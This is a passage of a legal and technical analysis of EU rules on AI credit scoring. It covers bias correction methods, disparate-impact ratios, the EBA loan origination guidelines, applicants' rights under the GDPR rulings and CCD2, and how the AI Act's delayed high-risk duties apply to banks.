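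Reweighing changes how much each past loan counts in training. For example, a lender might have 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 850 repaid and 200 belonged to the disadvantaged group. If repayment were unrelated to group, 170 of those 200 would have repaid, but only 150 did. The lender gives each of the 150 a weight of 170/150, or about 1.13, and each of the 50 who defaulted a weight of 30/50, or 0.6. The model then learns from data in which both groups appear to repay equally often. Adversarial debiasing instead trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. The model corrected in this way was more accurate than the plain logistic regression, and its approval rates for the two groups were much closer.

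A bank could in principle comply with the guidelines at a ratio of 0.58, 0.67 or 0.85, because they set no limit on the ratio. Whether it does comply depends first on which kind of bias the guidelines mean. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) is a discussion paper by staff of the French supervisor ACPR and not its official position. Chhun, Fliche and Uri read paragraphs 53(e), 54(a) and 55(a) as covering statistical bias and not discrimination. They argue that prudential rules exist to protect the financial system, not the customer. This reading fits the legal basis described in Section 4, but it fits less well with the guidelines' stated aim of treating consumers fairly or with the EBA's mention of unintended discrimination in its consultation replies.

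On the narrow reading, a ratio of 0.58 is not in itself a problem if the model predicts default equally well for both groups. A ratio of 0.85 could even be a problem. In the example above, a quarter of the disadvantaged group defaulted, but reweighing trains the model to predict a rate closer to 15%. If the true rate stays at 25%, the model may predict too few defaults in that group, which is a statistical bias. A bank that corrects a model this way would need to backtest it separately for each group.

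Under the wider reading, a bank at 0.67 would have a weak case if its only safeguard was to leave out sensitive attributes, since it would not have detected the gap. A bank that chose the neural network at 0.58 would have to explain why the extra accuracy justified a larger gap. Under either reading, discrimination law requires an objective and proportionate justification for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. That justification is harder to give when a correction lowers AUC by only 1.1 points. At 0.85 the bank would have a much stronger case, though it would still need the policies and documentation that paragraphs 54 and 55 require.

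American practice often uses a threshold of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule", which would separate the two uncorrected models from the two corrected ones. Chhun and colleagues found no scientific basis for using it as a general dividing line, and no requirement in EU law for equal approval rates in the financial sector. When most people get a loan, the ratio can also hide large differences in refusal rates. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is about 0.95, but the second group's refusal rate is twice as high.

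In Alcarva's logistic regression, the approval rate among creditworthy applicants was 16.5 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group, so the gap did not come only from refusing people who would have defaulted. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.162, where lower is better. Predicting a 15.2% risk for everyone would score about 0.129. If the test data had the same default rate as the whole sample, the model ranked borrowers usefully but its probabilities were badly off. Giving defaults extra weight in training sometimes causes this, and a backtest of the predicted default rates should catch it.

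Many lenders would struggle to run these tests. Reweighing requires data on who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions. In ACPR workshops in 2025, Chhun and colleagues found that financial firms almost always compared groups defined by one variable, such as gender. Such a test could easily miss a group defined by both ethnic and socioeconomic background, like Alcarva's.

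### Rights for applicants

These controls give refused applicants no rights. Applicants gained rights first from data protection law, through two rulings of the EU Court of Justice, and then from the new consumer credit directive.

The first ruling, SCHUFA (C-634/21), dates from 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

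Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not explain the score. A decision covered by Article 22 is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

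The ruling concerned a score from an outside agency, but it also weakens a bank's claim that its staff make the final decision. If a loan officer almost always follows a purchased score, the score still falls under Article 22, even though the officer signs the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what a customer must be told about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because of such an assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing an algorithm or a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. For example, the explanation could state that the model refused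 an applicant with a monthly income of EUR 1,800 but would have accepted the same person with EUR 2,100.

This standard is stricter than the EBA's, since a general feature ranking would hardly meet it. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The second Consumer Credit Directive (CCD2), Directive (EU) 2023/2225, goes further for consumer loans. Article 18(8) applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it also covers a scorecard that only informs a loan officer. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision, though they have no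 right to a favourable result. A bank whose human in the loop only explains decisions would not meet the duty to review.

Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects a credit application must tell the consumer without delay. Where relevant, it must also disclose that the assessment used automated processing, mention the right to a human assessment and explain how to contest the decision. It must refer the consumer to debt advice where appropriate.

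These duties also apply to non-bank lenders, so the Luxembourg borrower above can ask a person to look at the income figure even though the circular does not require the lender to backtest its model. But this helps only people who suspect an error and ask. The duties also cover only consumer credit of up to EUR 100,000, and mortgages remain under their own directive. A sole trader seeking a business loan has to rely on the GDPR, and a company generally cannot use either set of rules.

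Member states had to adopt national laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private lenders, so applicants in a country that is late may have to wait for its national law before they can enforce these rights against such lenders.

The 2008 directive lapsed on the same day, but for most purposes it still applies to loans already running. The guidelines still cite it in their provisions on subject matter, scope, definitions and proportionality. Under CCD2, references to the old directive are read as references to the new one, and Article 18 replaces the old Article 8 on creditworthiness, so the guidelines keep their basis in consumer credit law. On this reading, Section 5 should also cover loans below EUR 200, since CCD2 dropped the old minimum. However, the substitution does not add the new rights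 to the guidelines, and a lender that works only from the 2020 text will not find the duties in Article 18(8) and (9).

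## The guidelines alongside the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

CCD2 gives consumers rights over an automated assessment, while the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the AI system that produces it, from training data to daily use. Unlike the guidelines, the Act is binding law throughout the EU. Authorities can fine a company up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's main duties on high-risk systems. For credit scoring, those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

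### Why credit scoring is high-risk

Point 5(b) of Annex III to the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud. The reasons given in Recital 58 are that a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and that a model can repeat past discrimination. High-risk systems remain legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight.

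The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on a system's intended purpose. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so a bank cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a loan officer sign every decision. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never a system that profiles people. Credit scoring uses personal data to evaluate someone's finances, which is profiling, so this exemption will rarely help a bank.

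The Act and the guidelines cover different sets of models. The table compares the scope of paragraphs 54 and 55 with that of point 5(b) as the Commission's draft interprets it.

| Use of the model | Paragraphs 54 and 55 | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A bank scores consumers or mortgage applicants with AI | Yes | Yes |
| A non-bank lender does the same | No | Yes |
| A bank scores consumers with a simple scorecard | Yes | Only if the scorecard counts as AI |
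| A bank assesses companies from their accounts with AI | Yes | No |
| A bank uses AI to assess applicants for holiday loans only | Yes | No |
| A bank uses AI only to calculate its capital requirements | No | No |

The Act therefore closes part of the gap for customers of non-bank lenders. If the Luxembourg lender in the earlier example uses AI, it will need the data checks and human oversight that the CSSF's circular does not require. If it uses a simple scorecard, it may fall outside both sets of rules.

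Whether a scorecard counts as AI depends on Article 3(1), which defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A logistic regression fitted to past loans arguably does this. However, the Commission's 2025 guidance mentions logistic regression in a passage on established optimisation methods that fall outside the definition, and does not make clear whether the exclusion covers a scorecard that predicts defaults. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI regulation in financial services*, calls the scope of the definition a key question for the sector.

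For business loans, the Commission's draft counts sole traders as natural persons but excludes a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data. This is hard to defend, since a sole trader is personally liable for the debts of the business. The draft also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The EBA guidelines apply to a bank's automated model in all these cases.

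The draft excludes holiday loans because it does not class "leisure/travel loans" as an essential private service. This reasoning seems doubtful, because a borrower who cannot repay is in the same trouble whether the money paid for a holiday or a boiler. But the exclusion would probably help few lenders, since a model that assesses people for both essential and non-essential loans is still high-risk.

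The table simplifies the treatment of capital models. Under the "use test" in Article 144(1)(b) of the CRR, a bank that calculates its capital from internal ratings must also use those ratings in managing risk and approving credit. The European Commission considers that the use test does not by itself make a capital model high-risk, but a system that both calculates capital and assesses applicants is high-risk. If a separate scoring system takes the capital model's rating as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk.

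Two banks using the same equations could therefore have different duties because they divided their software differently. The draft leaves authorities and providers to decide case by case whether a bank has one system or two. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) welcomed the draft's clarifications for the financial sector but thought they were unlikely to resolve many of the sector's challenges.

### Building a model or buying one

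The Act assigns most duties to the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or commissions its development, and supplies or uses it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys one is normally only the deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it.

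A provider must manage the system's risks, meet the requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and security, and check that the system conforms to the Act before anyone uses it. For credit scoring, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and monitor it afterwards.

The deployer has fewer obligations. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, make sure the input data it controls are relevant, and tell applicants that it is using the system to make or support decisions about them. It must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

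In the earlier worked example, a price-comparison website sent income before tax to a model that expected income after tax. If the bank had bought the model, the Act would have required the vendor to specify the expected input in the instructions and the bank to supply it. The guidelines make the bank responsible for understanding and backtesting the model whether it built or bought it, so the bank cannot rely solely on the vendor's compliance with the Act.

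### The EBA's mapping exercise

In 2025 the EBA compared the Act's requirements for high-risk AI with existing EU law for banks and payment firms. *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the exercise focused on creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the EBA sent the results to two Commission departments in a letter dated 21 November 2025, with an annex matching the Act's requirements to existing obligations.

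The EBA sorted the requirements into three groups, depending on how the Act lets banks use their existing procedures:

- **Derogation.** Compliance with banking rules counts, at least in part, as compliance with the Act. Article 17, for example, requires a quality management system, but a bank largely meets this requirement by following the rules on internal governance.
- **Combination.** The bank must meet the Act's requirement but may build it into an existing procedure. Article 9(10) allows this for risk management.
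- **No synergy.** The Act offers no such relief. Banking law may still cover the same subject, as it does with data quality, but compliance with it does not count towards the Act.

The EBA found no significant contradictions between the Act and banking law, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones, so paragraphs 53 to 55 did not change. It treated much of the Act as complementary to what banks already do. Linklaters gives the example of a deployer's duties to monitor a system, keep logs and report incidents, which complement existing duties on risk, record-keeping and major computer failures.

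This finding is modest, because two rules can be compatible even when one requires much more than the other. Bird & Bird stress that banks must comply with both frameworks, and the structure of the Act supports this view. Meeting a prudential rule ensures compliance with the Act only where the Act contains a derogation, and the EBA cannot add derogations. The EBA also stated that the mapping is not supervisory guidance, so a bank cannot use it to prove compliance.

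National financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act against banks, including the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. At those banks, a national authority will therefore check the scoring system under the Act, while the ECB examines the system's governance under banking law. Article 74 requires the national authority to pass on findings that may matter to the ECB's work.

### What the Act adds

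The last column of this table applies the EBA's three groups to the text of the Act.

| Subject | Guidelines | AI Act | Relief for banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and bias | 53(e), 54(a), 55(a) | Article 10 | None |
| Human oversight | 38(h), 54(d) | Articles 14 and 26(2) | None |
| Technical documentation | 55 | Articles 11 and 18 | Derogation on how the bank keeps it |
| Logs | 61, 94 | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Derogation on how the bank keeps them |
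| Monitoring by the provider | 53(f), 54(c) | Article 72 | Combination |
| Monitoring by the deployer | 53(f), 54(c) | Article 26(5) | Derogation |
| Effect on fundamental rights | No equivalent | Article 27 | None |
| Explanation to the person | No equivalent; 53(d) concerns interpretable models | Article 86 | None |

Article 10 of the AI Act covers bias both as statistical error and as discrimination. Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If Chhun and colleagues are right that the guidelines concern only statistical bias, the duty to look for discrimination is a major addition. But like the guidelines, Article 10 sets no limit on differences in approval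 rates, so it would not settle whether a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67 is acceptable.

The Act also makes testing for bias easier. In its 2024 version, Article 10(5) allowed providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and they had to restrict access and delete the data afterwards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments moved this exception to a new Article 4a. The exception removes a legal obstacle, but a bank that has never asked applicants about their ethnic origin still has no such data to test with.

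On human oversight, paragraph 54(d) of the guidelines requires a procedure for overriding the model, while Article 14 of the AI Act also regulates the system's design. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to intervene in decisions, not only explain them, though the Act does not require a person to review every loan.

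**Documentation and logs.** Paragraph 55 already requires a bank to document its model's method, data and use. The Act specifies the contents in more detail and requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The system must record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

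This could help refused applicants, because paragraph 94 of the guidelines sets a retention period only for approved loans. But six months would be too short for a twelve-month backtest, so a bank that wants to reconstruct its model's errors should keep the logs longer.

Both the guidelines and the Act require continued monitoring of performance, but the Act adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of them. These incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The 120 unexpected defaults in the worked example would probably not count as a serious incident. If the income error had led the bank to refuse applicants in breach of discrimination law, the bank might have had to report it.

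A deployer that has reason to think its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. Under the guidelines, the bank decides whether to suspend. Article 26(5) lets banks fulfil the "monitoring obligation" through their internal governance rules, but the duty to suspend probably still applies.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers, including private companies, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use AI to assess creditworthiness. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, and its arrangements for human oversight and complaints. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority. Paragraphs 53 to 55 of the EBA guidelines cover risks to the bank's lending, but they do not require a similar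 assessment of the effects on applicants it rejects.

The Commission has yet to publish a template for the rights assessment, but a method for researchers on EU-funded AI projects gives some idea of how it could work. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a four-level scale for the likelihood and severity of harm to each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot offset a serious risk of discrimination. A bank used to adding up expected losses would have to assess each right separately instead.

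Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it adds little for consumers covered by CCD2. It should matter more to mortgage applicants, especially when a loan officer considers an AI score but does not rely on it enough to trigger the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

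Article 86 may not cover some decisions based on scores from outside agencies. It concerns decisions taken by the deployer, and the Commission's draft treats an agency that runs a scoring system as its deployer, even when a bank uses the score to make the decision. A bank that receives a score without using the system itself could therefore argue that Article 86 does not apply to it. Applicants would then have to rely on CCD2 or on the GDPR, under which the agency's score may itself count as a decision after the SCHUFA ruling.

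### The delay to December 2027

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), less than a week before the duties would have started. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026), but their duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August.

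One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. That standard covers quality management, where banks already have a broad derogation. The standards that would help banks more, such as those on data and human oversight, were still in development.

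The delay also means that more models may be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules for years. Under Article 111(2), these rules will not apply to a system in service before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission suggests using the existing rules on material changes to IRB models to help judge which changes are significant. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it without meeting the new requirements, although the guidelines would apply from the first day.

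The two sets of rules could then create conflicting incentives. Suppose a backtest in 2028 shows that the model performs badly. Paragraph 53(f) requires timely fixes to models based on new technology. Correcting an income field would probably not count as a significant design change. Rebuilding the model with new variables might, and the bank would then have to comply with the Act in full. This gives the bank a reason to choose a small repair even where a new design would work better. A supervisor applying the guidelines should look closely at that choice.

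Banks also have to prepare without final guidance on classification. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, expected a final version by the end of the year in its guide *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December, so the answers on holiday loans, company owners and capital models could still change.

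Guidance on how the Act fits with other EU law also appears to be overdue. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* that the Commission planned to issue it around the third quarter of 2026. The plans he described covered data protection, product safety, online platforms and copyright. They did not mention banking law, so the guidance may not answer the questions that the EBA's mapping left open.

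### The EBA's review of credit risk rules

The EBA is meanwhile reviewing its own rules. In a 2025 report on regulatory efficiency, it recommended reviewing all the technical standards and guidelines it has developed since its creation, starting with credit risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA launches consultation on simplifying the credit risk framework* (2026). That description is broad enough to include the loan origination guidelines.

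The first step, the EBA's discussion paper *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026, EBA/DP/2026/01), mainly concerns the rules for calculating minimum capital. It covers property loans, external credit ratings and the IRB approach, and does not propose changes to paragraphs 53 to 55 of the guidelines. One idea is to harmonise the requirements on whether data represent the borrowers to whom a capital model applies, which could indirectly affect a bank that uses the same data for its lending model.

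A separate EBA project to streamline the supervisory review may matter more. Supervisors use that review to check lending models, so changing it could alter how closely they examine a scorecard even if paragraphs 53 to 55 stay the same.
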